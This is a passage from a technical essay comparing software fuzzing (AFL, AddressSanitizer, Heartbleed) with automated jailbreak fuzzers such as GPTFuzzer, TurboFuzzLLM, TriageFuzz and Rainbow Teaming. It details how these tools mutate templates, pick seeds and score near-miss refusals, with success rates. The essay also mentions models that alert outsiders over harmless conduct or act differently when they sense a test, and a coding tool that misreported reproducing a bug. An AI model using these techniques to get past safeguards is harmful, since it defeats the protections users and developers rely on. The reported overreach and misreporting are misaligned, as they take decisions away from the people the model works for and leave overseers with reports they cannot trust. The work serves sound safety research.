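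AddressSanitizer misses some errors. If a program has an array of 100 bytes and writes to position 500, the write can skip the redzone and land in another valid object. A program that allocates and frees a lot of memory can push an old object out of the quarantine, and a later use of that object can then go undetected. AddressSanitizer can also miss an unaligned access that runs past the end of an object, because checking for that case would slow down every other access.

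Serebryany and colleagues claim that the tool raises no false alarms, though they had to remove several kinds during development. In one kind, the compiler merged two reads from a three-byte object into a single four-byte read, which was harmless but ran past the end of the object. They stopped the compiler from merging reads this way. They also found code that deliberately reads outside its objects, so they added a way for programmers to exempt a function from checking, which they needed once in all of Chromium.

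### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw made public in April 2014, is the clearest case for a sanitizer. An OpenSSL feature lets a browser or server send a short "heartbeat" message and get the same text back, to confirm that the connection still works. The message also includes a two-byte number giving the text's length, which OpenSSL didn't check against the actual length. If someone sent one byte of text with a stated length of 65,535, the server copied 65,535 bytes into its reply, starting with the text and continuing into whatever came next in memory. The extra bytes could include passwords or the server's private key.

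This doesn't crash the server. The copy only reads the neighbouring memory, so it corrupts nothing, and that memory usually belongs to the same process, so the processor raises no fault. The server sends a well-formed reply and keeps running, so OpenSSL passes by the standard of the 1989 UNIX study.

With AddressSanitizer compiled in, the copy hits a redzone when it runs past the end of the buffer holding the message, and the program stops. Google's *Finding Heartbleed*, a tutorial for its ClusterFuzz system, has readers fuzz the old version of OpenSSL and wait for a report titled "Heap-buffer-overflow READ". (AddressSanitizer can also run in a cheaper mode that checks only writes and costs 26% instead of 73%. That mode would have missed Heartbleed.)

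It is harder to say whether fuzzing would have caught the flaw before 2014. A year after the disclosure, Boeck (2015) reported in *How Heartbleed could've been found* that he had rediscovered it with AFL and AddressSanitizer. He called his setup reasonably simple and said that it needed no prior knowledge of the bug's specifics. Zalewski (2015), who wrote AFL, replied on a public security mailing list that he was happy on some level, but that he tried to be sceptical when people made such claims for other tools and it was only fair to treat his own the same way. Developers of several other kinds of analysis tool had also announced that theirs would have found Heartbleed.

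His caution seems right for any claim that a tool could also have found a famous bug, because a person who knows which library contains the bug will pick that library and keep going until the bug turns up. The experiment does show that AFL can produce a message that triggers the error and that the combination of tools can detect it. Neither AFL nor AddressSanitizer needed any rule about heartbeats or secret keys.

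### When two crashes are the same bug

A fuzzer that finds one bug will usually find it thousands of times, because most small changes to a crashing file still crash the program. Someone then has to sort these files by bug, which is tedious to do by hand.

Grouping crashes by the address of the failing instruction merges different bugs, because many unrelated mistakes fail inside the same library routine, such as strcpy, which copies text. Comparing call stacks, the lists of functions that were active when the program failed, can split one bug into several. If a function calls itself, the same fault can occur five, six or seven calls deep, and each depth gives a different list. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, gives a probable example from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. ClusterFuzz filed what was most likely one bug as two because the stack traces differed slightly, then closed the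 second report when a fix for the first also stopped the second crash.

AFL uses its record of jumps instead. AFL++'s copy of Zalewski's design document gives the rule, under which a crash counts as unique if either of these holds:

- The run made a jump that no earlier crashing run had made.
- The run lacked a jump that every earlier crashing run had made.

The second condition catches a fault that ends the program sooner than the other faults did. Such a run may make no new jumps, but it will lack the jumps that the other runs made later.

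To see how the rule can fail, imagine a small image program. Block A reads the header and jumps to B for greyscale pictures or C for colour. Both lead to D, which processes the title and the picture's height, and D leads to E, which copies a comment. There are three bugs. A long title overflows a buffer in D, a height of zero causes a division by zero in D, and a long comment overflows a buffer in E. The fuzzer produces four crashes in this order:

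| Crash | Path | Actual bug | AFL's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D | Long title | Unique, as the first crash |
| 2 | A, C, D | Long title | Unique, because A to C is new |
| 3 | A, B, D | Zero height | Duplicate, so AFL discards it |
| 4 | A, B, D, E | Long comment | Unique, because D to E is new |

AFL's count of three unique crashes matches the program's three bugs only by coincidence, because AFL counted the title bug twice and discarded the only evidence of the division by zero. If the developer fixes the title bug and fuzzes again, the zero-height crash may appear.

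Zalewski acknowledges that the rule inflates the count early in a session but says the effect is strongly self-limiting. This is because each jump can be new only once. If a format has 20 optional features and one bug sits in code that runs after all of them, a rule that compared whole paths could report that bug as 2^20, or about a million, different crashes. AFL's rule reports it at most 21 times, once for the first crash and once for each feature whose other setting turns up later. Since one bug can still be reported more than once, AFL's "unique crashes" is a count of files worth looking at, not of bugs.

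### From a crash to a bug report

The saved file may be long and full of irrelevant damage. AFL leaves it as it found it, so that a person can compare it with the parent file that didn't crash. A separate tool, afl-tmin, makes a smaller copy. It changes the file, runs the program again, and keeps the change if the program still crashes. The steps run from coarse to fine:

1. Overwrite large blocks with the character "0".
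2. Delete blocks, starting with big ones and moving to smaller ones.
3. Take each distinct character in the file and try to replace all its occurrences with "0" at once.
4. Try the same replacement on the remaining bytes one at a time.

The bytes that remain after minimization are probably the ones that matter to the crash. If a 10,000-byte picture shrinks to 40 bytes, of which 35 are zeros, the developer has five bytes to explain. afl-tmin accepts any crash, so a file that first triggered one bug can end up triggering another. Comparing the sanitizer's reports from before and after minimization guards against this.

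AFL can also help determine how dangerous the fault is. In its crash exploration mode, it starts from a crashing file and fuzzes as usual but discards every input that doesn't crash. This produces a collection of inputs that reach the fault in different ways. Some may get past the point where the original file crashed the program and show, for example, that whoever made the file can choose the address the program writes to.

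A good bug report contains the small file that triggers the failure, the sanitizer's output and the version of the program. AddressSanitizer's output identifies the faulty access, and by default the tool also records where the program allocated and freed the object. The Fuzzing Project published such a report for uudecode, a utility that decodes files sent as text. AFL had found an input that makes uudecode read outside a buffer, an error visible only with AddressSanitizer or a similar tool. The developers learned of the bug on 4 March 2015 and released a fixed version on 30 May.

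Reports in this form are persuasive whether a person or a program found the bug. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 of them in one email. He maintains radare2, a toolkit of over a million lines of code for analysing compiled programs, mostly alone and as a hobby. Anthropic's scanning service had used a Claude model to find the bugs, and each report included an AddressSanitizer log and an input that reproduced the bug. He could test every report and spotted no false positives. He had already used AddressSanitizer as the oracle when fuzzing the same code for years, so the new part was the search.

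Replaying the crashing input after a repair does not prove that the bug is fixed, because a patch can block one route to the fault and leave the mistake in place. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports an experiment at Northwestern University on 112 real security bugs. The newest AI model's patches stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time.

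### Failures that end normally

Suppose an online shop shows each order at a web address that ends in the order's number. A customer logs in, changes the number and sees a stranger's order. The program never checked that the order belonged to the customer, but it read only memory that it owned, produced a well-formed page and finished normally, so no sanitizer for memory errors can detect the bug.

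Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as cases where software conflicts with "the implicit rules that govern how it should work", which programmers call invariants. For example, the rule that customers see only their own orders may not appear anywhere in the code, and a tool can't check a rule that nobody has written down.

Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of knowing the right result for a given input. The problem is older than fuzzing. Testiloquent's *SW Bugs*, a set of teaching notes, cites Glen Myers's 1979 book *The Art of Software Testing*, which drew on data from IBM projects. Testers there were less likely to recognise a bug when their test didn't include an expected result. A person who writes ten tests can work out ten expected results. A fuzzer runs a thousand inputs a second, too many for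 anyone to do this, so it uses a rule that holds for every input, such as "don't crash". A jailbroken answer from a language model is the same kind of failure as the shop's.

Without a crash, even careful reviewers can disagree about whether there is a bug. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* covers a November 2026 comparison in which the security firm Echo had three AI models audit the same three open-source packages. One model rated a flaw critical, another rated it high, and the third treated it as documented behaviour. Each model ran only once, so some of the disagreement may be chance, but a segmentation fault would have left much less room for disagreement.

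### Differential testing and assertions

One partial solution is to get the expected result from a second program. In differential testing, the fuzzer gives the same input to two programs that should do the same thing, such as two compilers for one language or the old and new versions of a library, and reports any difference. Wolfram, in *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, treats the second program as a specification of the first. He shows two Turing machines, which are very simple abstract computers, whose results match for inputs up to 26 but differ at 27, so a tester who stopped at 26 would have found no difference.

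The method works without anyone knowing the right answer, but it needs a second program that does the same job, which most software doesn't have. When the two programs behave differently, the tester still doesn't know which is wrong, and sometimes neither is. C, for instance, lets a compiler choose the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments, so two correct compilers can produce programs that behave differently. If both programs contain the same mistake, perhaps because their developers misread the same standard, the test won't detect it.

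The other common substitute is an assertion, a line of code stating a condition that must be true at that point. A banking program might assert that the total across all accounts is the same after a transfer as before it. If the condition is false, the program aborts with signal 6, and AFL can find the failure as a crash without being modified. Zalewski's suggestion to abort when two arithmetic libraries disagree on a sum combines the two methods.

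Assertions catch only the mistakes that a developer thought to check for. The developer who forgot to compare the order's owner with the customer would probably also have forgotten to assert that they match. Rules that cover a whole program are more useful here, because one person can write them without anticipating each mistake. A test for the shop could log in as one customer, request thousands of addresses, and abort if any reply contained another customer's name.

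Language models can now propose some of these rules. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, built an agent that reads a Python library and infers general properties that its code should satisfy, for example, that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. The agent then tests each property on many generated inputs. It found bugs in widely used packages including NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, and developers have patched several. The researchers describe validating the findings extensively by hand before reporting any. A failed test can mean either that the library is wrong or that the agent inferred a property that the library was never meant to have.

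Existing tests can help verify bugs found with language models. *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, from the database company Materialize, reports finding hundreds of valuable bugs this way and calls the company's existing test frameworks an "essential oracle" for verifying them. A person still had to watch the AI coding tool. In one session, it reported that it had reproduced a bug after inserting an artificial failure that completely changed which code ran.

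### Searching for logic bugs by reading the code

Anthropic's study, published on 2 December 2026, tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs without a general oracle. The researchers looked first for historical logic bugs and then for zero-days, flaws the software's developers don't yet know about. The simplest methods worked best. According to a summary by the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, the most effective was agentic code review, in which the model actively explores the software instead of commenting on a single passage. The models could find bugs without human guidance or supporting tools.

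The study's two halves, on historical bugs and zero-days, complement each other. For a historical bug, the developers' fix shows what was wrong, so the researchers can count hits and misses. But a model may have seen the bug or its fix during training, which would make it look better than it is. Zero-days mostly remove that worry but bring back the oracle problem, because somebody has to decide whether each new finding is real. The result comes from a company that sells such models, though a finding that elaborate methods add little would not obviously help it sell them.

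Checking which candidate bugs are real can take longer than finding them. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) mentions the security company Forescout's study of networking software. Automated analysis took about 10 hours and produced 312 distinct candidates. Validation took about 80 more hours and confirmed 99 of them. The maintainer of radare2 could skip most of this kind of validation because his 372 reports came with proof.

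The largest count that separates crashes from quieter failures comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In August 2026 it reported on NOVA, an automated system that reads source code. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*, NOVA went through 3,915 open-source projects in two months and produced 14,090 vulnerabilities that passed its own validation process. Unit 42 sorted them by type:

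| Category | Findings | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and calculation errors | 557 | 4.0% |
| Those plus resource-management and denial-of-service problems | 1,121 | 8.0% |
| Everything else | 12,969 | 92.0% |

The middle row is Unit 42's estimate of what fuzzers handle well. The last row includes missing permission checks, like the shop's, and path traversal, in which a user tricks a program into opening files outside its permitted folder.

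Nobody outside the company can check these figures. Unit 42 has not named the affected projects, published any standard public vulnerability identifiers, or said when it told the maintainers. Only 85 findings matched anything on public record. The findings were also unevenly distributed, with over half coming from four of the six project groups, which together contained fewer than a hundred projects.

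Even if every finding is real, the 8% depends on which software NOVA examined. Its findings in C and C++ clustered in memory safety, where fuzzers do best. In PHP, Java and Python, broken access control dominated. Those languages manage memory automatically, so the overflows that AddressSanitizer detects are rare in them. A collection with more C libraries would have given fuzzers a larger share. Projects that people have fuzzed for years will also have fewer memory errors left to find.

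## Jailbreak fuzzers: what guides the search when there is no coverage

AFL can tell two harmless runs apart because its compiler adds code that records each one. Someone who sends prompts to a commercial language model gets back only text. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *LLM-Fuzzer*, the conference version of the GPTFuzzer work, that their tool has neither code coverage nor crashes to guide it. So only the judge's verdict guides the search.

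### GPTFuzzer's seeds and rewrites

Yu and colleagues collected their first seeds from jailbreak templates that people had shared online. They removed templates that suited only one question and condensed those that needed several exchanges into a single message, so that each test would take one query. This left 77 templates.

Yu and colleagues tried each of the 77 templates with each of 100 forbidden questions on three 2023 models. On ChatGPT, an average of about 22 templates worked per question. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model that Meta had trained intensively to refuse, the average was below one, and 47 templates failed on every question. The best single template got answers to 20% of the questions, and the best five together got answers to 47%. They ran most of their later experiments on Llama-2, because the templates had already gotten the other two models to answer nearly every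 question.

AFL's mutations don't suit text, because a sentence with randomly flipped bits is usually gibberish. GPTFuzzer instead has ChatGPT rewrite a template in one of five ways:

- Generate writes a new template in the same style with a different scenario.
- Crossover merges two templates.
- Expand adds material at the beginning.
- Shorten condenses the template.
- Rephrase changes the wording and keeps the meaning.

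ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, so the same operation on the same template gives a different result each time.

In the main experiment, the fuzzer tests each new template on all 100 questions, using one query per question. Its judge, a small classifier that Yu and colleagues trained for the purpose, labels the answers. The template's reward is the share of questions on which it succeeded. The fuzzer adds the template to the pool if the reward is above zero and discards it otherwise.

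### Choosing which template to rewrite

Some templates are much more productive than others, so the fuzzer should return to the good ones. But a template that has had only two turns may just have been unlucky. The UCB formula (for "upper confidence bound") balances these two concerns by giving each template a score and picking the highest:

```
score = r + c * sqrt(2 * ln(N) / (n + 1))
```

Here r is the template's average reward so far, n is the number of times the fuzzer has picked it, N is the total number of rounds, and c is a constant that sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is large for templates the fuzzer has rarely picked and shrinks as it picks them more often.

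Suppose c is 0.5 and the fuzzer has run 100 rounds. Template A has had 40 turns and an average reward of 0.20, so its score is 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44. Template B has had three turns and an average of 0.10, so its score is 0.10 + 0.76 = 0.86. Considering only these two templates, the fuzzer picks B despite its lower average. If B's average stays at 0.10, the fuzzer keeps picking B until it has had 20 turns and then goes back to A.

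Yu and colleagues worried that UCB would settle too early on one successful template and its descendants. Their alternative, MCTS-Explore, arranges the pool as a tree. The 77 original templates are the first level, and each successful rewrite becomes a child of the template it came from. The fuzzer starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score, using much the same formula as UCB, until it reaches a template with no children. It rewrites that template, then updates the running average reward of every template on the path.

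Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, would never again pick a template that already has children, so Yu and colleagues added a fixed chance of stopping at each step on the way down. They also reduced the reward as the path gets longer, to keep one long line of descendants from using up all the queries, and set a minimum reward for any success.

### What a failed template leaves behind

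When a rewrite fails on every question, the fuzzer records only that the parent template was selected again without reward, which lowers the parent's average reward. Failures therefore help the fuzzer decide which templates to stop trying, but it treats a near miss like any other failure.

Yu and colleagues' own classification of answers makes the loss visible. They sort answers into four kinds:

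- Full refusal, where the model declines outright.
- Partial refusal, where it takes on the role or tone that the template asks for but withholds the forbidden content.
- Partial compliance, where it gives the content along with a warning.
- Full compliance, where it gives the content without any warning.

The judge merges these into two labels and counts both kinds of refusal as failures. A template that moves the model from full to partial refusal may be like an input that gets the first letter right in the "bad!" example. This is uncertain because nobody can see checks inside the model, and a model that plays a role while refusing could be no closer to answering than one that refuses flatly.

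Testing each template on 100 questions gives partial credit to templates that work on only some of them. A template that works on only the easiest question joins the pool with a reward of 0.01. A rewrite of it may work on three questions, and a rewrite of that on ten, so the fuzzer can progress from easy questions to harder ones.

The fuzzer can't build on successful templates in this way when it attacks one question alone. Yu and colleagues also tested this setting on the 46 questions that had withstood all 77 templates on Llama-2, allowing 500 queries per question and stopping at the first success. The pool accepts only successful templates, so it can't grow before the run ends. Unless the fuzzer carries its pool over from one question to the next, every template it tests is a single rewrite of a starting template. All rewards are zero until the run ends, so the selection formula favours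 whichever template has been chosen least often, and the queries spread about evenly over the starting templates.

Starting from all 77 templates, the fuzzer found jailbreaks for 43 of the 46 questions, using 178 queries on average. Starting from the five best templates, it found jailbreaks for all 46, using an average of 22. Most of the guidance therefore came from knowing which five templates to start with. Yu and colleagues knew this from an earlier test of every template on every question, which took 7,700 queries on Llama-2. Templates that had failed on every question in that test sometimes worked after a rewrite, though the fuzzer needed far more queries.

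### The ablation on Llama-2

Yu and colleagues replaced the tool's parts one at a time and reran the 100-question attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat to find out what each part contributes. Each version had 50,000 queries and started from all 77 templates.

| How the fuzzer picks a template | Best single template | Best five together |
|---|---|---|
| No fuzzing (human-written templates) | 20% | 47% |
| At random | 37% | 55% |
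| Round robin (each in turn) | 29% | 59% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% |
| MCTS-Explore (full method) | 60% | 87% |

Going from random choice to UCB added 18 points for the best template and 26 for the best five. So the judge's verdicts are useful feedback once some templates have succeeded, even though they don't record near misses. Going from UCB to the tree search added much less. Yu and colleagues report one result per version, with no spread over repeated runs, and random choice and round robin rank in opposite orders in the two columns, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise.

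The choice of rewriting operation mattered about as much. The fuzzer reached 47% and 72% with crossover alone, and 23% and 49% with shortening alone, which was hardly better than the human-written templates.

All four fuzzing versions keep only templates that have succeeded, so the table measures the value of choosing well among successes. It can't show what the fuzzer loses by discarding failures. Unlike Zalewski's test on GNU patch, this one has no blind version for comparison. The nearest thing is a baseline in which ChatGPT rewrote the best human template five times with no feedback. Its best five results on the Llama-2 models stayed below 20%. But the fuzzer tried about 500 templates, so feedback isn't the only difference between them.

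### The price of a query

Five hundred templates is a tiny search for ordinary fuzzing. A fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second would finish 50,000 runs in under a minute. Yu and colleagues report that building and testing GPTFuzzer used over 300 million tokens (the word fragments that companies bill for) in queries to ChatGPT. They also warn that a company may block an account that sends so many queries.

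*PAPILLON* (2024), which presents a competing fuzzer, reports attack costs in dollars. GPTFuzzer needed an average of 44.6 queries on GPT-4 to reach a 30% success rate on ten questions, at about $22.55. PAIR, an earlier method in which one language model repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's answers, needed 84.5 queries for the same rate but cost only about $11.78. GPTFuzzer cost more despite using fewer queries because its prompts averaged 534 tokens, compared with 68 for PAIR.

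Zalewski could use a mostly blind mutation strategy because each run took almost no compute. Jailbreak fuzzers can't do the same because each query to a language model takes much more, so much of the work since 2023 has tried to get more out of each query.

### Giving up sooner

*TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon Web Services, describes two problems with using GPTFuzzer in practice. GPTFuzzer's templates often succeeded on the same questions and failed on the harder ones. It also tried each new template on every question, even when the template was clearly useless.

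Their fuzzer keeps the same loop and the same rule for the pool, with these changes:

- It tries a new template on the questions in random order and drops the template once 10% of the questions have produced no success.
- It learns which kind of rewriting works best for the descendants of each original template, and picks that kind more often.
- It has five additional rewriting operations. Some of them have a language model imitate the changes that produced the best templates so far.
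- It removes a question from the list as soon as one template breaks it.

Goel and colleagues compared the two fuzzers on 200 questions from HarmBench, a public test set, with 4,000 queries per target model. They gave GPTFuzzer the same judge, rewriting model and rule for removing broken questions as the other fuzzer. Queries per success is the total number of queries divided by the number of questions broken, so it includes unsuccessful queries.

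| Target model | Questions broken, GPTFuzzer | Questions broken, TurboFuzzLLM | Queries per success, GPTFuzzer | Queries per success, TurboFuzzLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 98% | 73.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 34% | 100% | 60.3 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 100% | 34.8 | 13.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 100% | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 36% | 100% | 57.1 | 10.2 |

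They then removed the changes one group at a time, using GPT-4o as the target. The success rate fell from 98% to 76% without the learned selection methods, to 54% without the new rewriting operations, and to 31% without the rule for dropping bad templates early, which is close to GPTFuzzer's 28%.

The number of queries used on each template explains most of this. GPTFuzzer can use up to 200 queries on a useless template, so a budget of 4,000 queries covers only 20 to 30 templates. If the fuzzer drops a template after 20 failures, the same budget covers up to 200 useless ones. The biggest single improvement in this line of work therefore came from using fewer queries on useless templates, without learning anything new from failed answers. With five times the budget, GPTFuzzer reached 69%, at 144 queries per success.

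The fuzzer in *PAPILLON* starts with an empty seed pool and has a language model write a new template for each question, with a handful of attempts per question. Templates that succeed go into the pool, and in a second stage the fuzzer adapts them to the questions that no template has yet worked on. Templates that worked on easy questions thus become seeds for hard ones. GPTFuzzer also builds on its successful templates, but doesn't split the search into two stages. *PAPILLON*'s fuzzer reached success rates above 90% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 80% on GPT-4 and 74% on Gemini-Pro. *When LLM Meets DRL* trains an agent by reinforcement learning to guide this kind of search and make it less random.

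*JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) is designed for speed. Gohil observes that software fuzzers get quick feedback from instrumentation and that language models have no equivalent. His fuzzer changes templates by swapping in synonyms, which takes almost no time compared with a rewrite by a language model, and it spends 94% of its running time waiting for the target to answer. Across nine models, it jailbroke the target on 99% of questions on average, with about seven queries and 60 seconds per question. Seven queries leave little room for the search to build on its own results, so most of the success probably comes from the seed templates, which Gohil wrote for the tool because developers had often already defended against the published ones.

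These figures are not directly comparable, because the papers use different questions, judges and budgets, and each team ran the competing tools itself. In Goel and colleagues' table, GPTFuzzer alone needs 3 to 73 queries per success, depending on the target.

### Credit for a near miss

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, score failed prompts. They can't look inside the target, so they run their own second model, the surrogate. They trained a simple classifier on the surrogate's internal activity to separate prompts it would refuse from harmless ones. For each new prompt, the classifier returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how strongly the surrogate tends to refuse it.

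Their fuzzer, TriageFuzz, produces a batch of rewrites and sends them to the target. If one succeeds, the search ends. If all fail, the fuzzer scores them on the surrogate and divides the next batch among them, giving more rewrites to those with lower refusal scores. A prompt with score s gets a share proportional to exp(−s/τ), where the constant τ controls how strongly the fuzzer favours the lowest-scoring prompts. Suppose three failed prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, τ is 0.2, and the next batch has ten rewrites. The shares are about 4%, 18% and 79%, so the fuzzer makes no rewrites of the 0.9 prompt, two of the 0.6 prompt and eight of the 0.3 prompt.

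Unlike GPTFuzzer, which adds successful prompts to its pool, TriageFuzz builds only on prompts that have failed. Its surrogate also guides mutation by estimating which words in a prompt contribute most to the refusal. The fuzzer rewrites those words and mostly leaves the rest unchanged.

The method depends on different models refusing the same prompts. Chen and colleagues scored a set of prompts on several models and found that the rankings agreed closely, with correlations often near 0.9. That figure probably makes the method look better than it is, because the set mixed plainly harmful requests with benign ones, and any two models will be more likely to refuse the harmful ones. The fuzzer has to rank several disguised versions of the same harmful request, which is harder.

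Still, the results under a tight budget are strong. These are success rates within 25 queries per question:

| Target model | GPTFuzzer | TriageFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 36.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 45.5% | 93.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 3.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 10.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 93.0% |

GPTFuzzer is a weak baseline because 25 queries are too few to try each of its original 77 seeds once. On Llama3-8B, Chen and colleagues' fuzzer has a success rate of 88%, compared with 48.5% for TAP, an extension of PAIR that discards unpromising prompts before sending them. Chen and colleagues also ran a version that chose at random which words to rewrite, and its success rate rose more slowly. That comparison tests where the fuzzer makes its changes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the credit for near misses.

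TriageFuzz reached success rates of 84% on GPT-4o and 94% on GPT-3.5 within 25 queries. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates don't show how well it would do against the leading models of late 2026.

Among these tools, the surrogate's score is closest to AFL's feedback because it distinguishes between two runs that both failed. But AFL measures the program it is testing, while TriageFuzz measures a different model and assumes that the target is similar. Tools such as NeuronFuzz look for a signal inside the target.

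Other recent fuzzers also changed what they keep. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) describes Mastermind, a fuzzer that works on multi-turn conversations. It stores a list of attack strategies and represents each test by which strategies it uses, so 20 strategies allow about a million combinations. Each test gets a graded vulnerability score, and the fuzzer combines the higher-scoring tests. The paper calls this grey-box fuzzing, but the score comes from the oracle that assesses the result, the equivalent of AFL's crash check.

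*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for keeping an input. It fuzzes the chat template, the fixed formatting that software places around each message so the model can tell who is speaking. A variant enters the search tree only if its success rate is above average and the model still answers ordinary questions almost as accurately as before. The rule is stricter because a tree that accepts every mutated seed grows quickly and the search becomes redundant. AFL ignores the overall order of a run for a similar reason.

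The accuracy condition excludes attacks that succeed only by damaging the model's output. Earlier work had removed the chat template altogether, which could get past refusals but often left the model repeating itself. Across twelve open models, Shen and colleagues report an average success rate of 98.2% and an accuracy loss of 1.1%. An attacker usually has to control the software around the model to change its chat template, so the result applies most directly to open models. On five commercial models, where they could only imitate the formatting inside an ordinary prompt, the average success rate was 90%.

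*OrchJail* (2026) extends the method beyond chatbots to agents that make pictures by calling a series of image tools. The fuzzer uses the agent's list of tools when writing seeds, because an agent may produce in several steps a picture it would refuse to make in one. A test counts as a success only if the agent doesn't refuse and the picture matches the forbidden request closely enough.

### Filling a grid

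A fuzzer guided only by success tends to find many versions of one attack. Goel and colleagues saw this when GPTFuzzer's templates kept succeeding on the same questions. In ordinary fuzzing, coverage feedback prevents this.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) instead gets variety from a family of methods called quality-diversity search. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) traces the family to Novelty Search (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) and MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015), which both keep a varied archive of solutions instead of a single best one.

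MAP-Elites lays the archive out as a grid. Each axis is a feature of the solutions, and each cell holds the best solution found so far with that combination of features. The method picks a stored solution at random, changes it, and puts the result in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

Rainbow Teaming applies this to prompts. In its safety version, one axis is the type of risk, such as criminal planning, and the other is the style of attack, such as role play. With ten of each, the grid has 100 cells. Each round works as follows:

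1. The method picks a prompt from the grid, and separately picks a cell for the new prompt to fill.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's risk type and attack style.
3. The target model answers.
4. A language model that acts as the judge compares the new prompt with the cell's current one, and the better prompt stays.

Suppose the method has a role-play prompt about criminal planning and picks the cell for role play and cybercrime. The rewrite may need only small changes, because a prompt that works for one kind of request often works for another. Unlike GPTFuzzer, this method keeps a prompt that hasn't yet succeeded as long as it is the best of its type, so a weak first prompt can enter an empty cell and improve over later rounds.

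The grid resembles AFL's favoured set, which covers every known jump with small, fast inputs. AFL's table records jumps the program made during a run, and the fuzzer discovers which jumps exist by making them happen. A cell in Rainbow Teaming instead describes the prompt, and the method assigns the cell before the target has answered. A full grid means the method has tried every type of prompt on its list. Two prompts in different cells may succeed for the same reason inside the model, and two in the same cell may succeed for different reasons.

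People choose the axes of the archive. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which restates the method, says that each dimension corresponds to a feature defined in advance. (*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* instead describes Rainbow Teaming as working over a learned embedding space, which doesn't match Rainbow Teaming's own account.) *RainbowPlus* (2025) adapts its axes from the list of risks behind Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, so its search is only as broad as a list drawn up for another purpose. Unlisted risks and unnamed styles of attack have no cells of their own. The method can't discover them as new regions, because a prompt of an unlisted kind would have to go into the nearest cell and compete there with prompts of a different sort.

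The cells can also be too coarse. Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt per cell, so a second good attack of the same type either replaces the first or is discarded. RainbowPlus keeps every prompt in a cell that scores above 0.6 and is worded differently enough from the others. This yields more attacks but no new types.

The method in the 2026 quality-diversity paper searches at a more abstract level by evolving short descriptions of attack strategies. It labels each cell of its grid by strategy and by how the attack encodes the request, so a developer can see which strategies a model is weak against. Making the grid readable requires a smaller search space.

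### Searching for other kinds of failure

All these tools look for an answer that the model should have refused to give. But a model can also fail without being asked a forbidden question, for example by deceiving the person it works for, flattering a user who is losing touch with reality, or taking a drastic step that nobody asked for.

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for such behaviour. An auditor model receives a short written scenario, plays the user and any software tools in the scenario, and holds a long conversation with the target model. A judge model then scores the transcript on a list of worrying behaviours, so that people can read the worst transcripts first. In the first published test, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios against 14 models.

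One set of scenarios put the target model inside an organisation and let it come across evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report it to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as a company putting sugar in its sweets. A list of forbidden questions would not have revealed this behaviour, because nobody in the conversation asks for anything forbidden.

Like a fuzzer, Petri has seeds, a target and an oracle, but its seed pool doesn't grow. Each scenario runs separately, so a discovery in one doesn't become a seed for the next. The feedback operates within a single conversation, where the auditor reads each reply before writing its next message and can return to an earlier point to try a different approach. This lets the auditor follow up a reply that looks promising but isn't yet a failure, although it can judge what is promising only by reading the text.

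Petri's variety comes from its scenario list, so it is limited, like the grids, to situations that people decided in advance were worth testing. The auditor has more freedom than a grid cell allows, because it improvises the conversation and the target may do something the scenario's author didn't expect.

Petri 2.0, from January 2026, added 70 scenarios and a classifier that checks whether the auditor's messages look like real use. The auditor revises those that don't. This matters because models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and may behave better as a result, so a clean transcript can be misleading. AFL doesn't have this problem, because an image library decodes a file in the same way whether a fuzzer or a browser supplies it.

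## Coverage inside a neural network: attempts to supply the missing signal

GPTFuzzer and most of its successors use only the text that a model returns. Someone who has the model's parameters can also record every number it calculates while producing an answer. Researchers were trying to turn these numbers into a form of coverage by 2017, six years before GPTFuzzer, though mostly for networks that classified images or steered cars.

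### Every input runs the same code

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a table of learned numbers, applies a simple function to each result, and passes the new numbers to the next layer. A unit, or neuron, is the part of a layer that produces one of these numbers, and that number is its activation for the given input.

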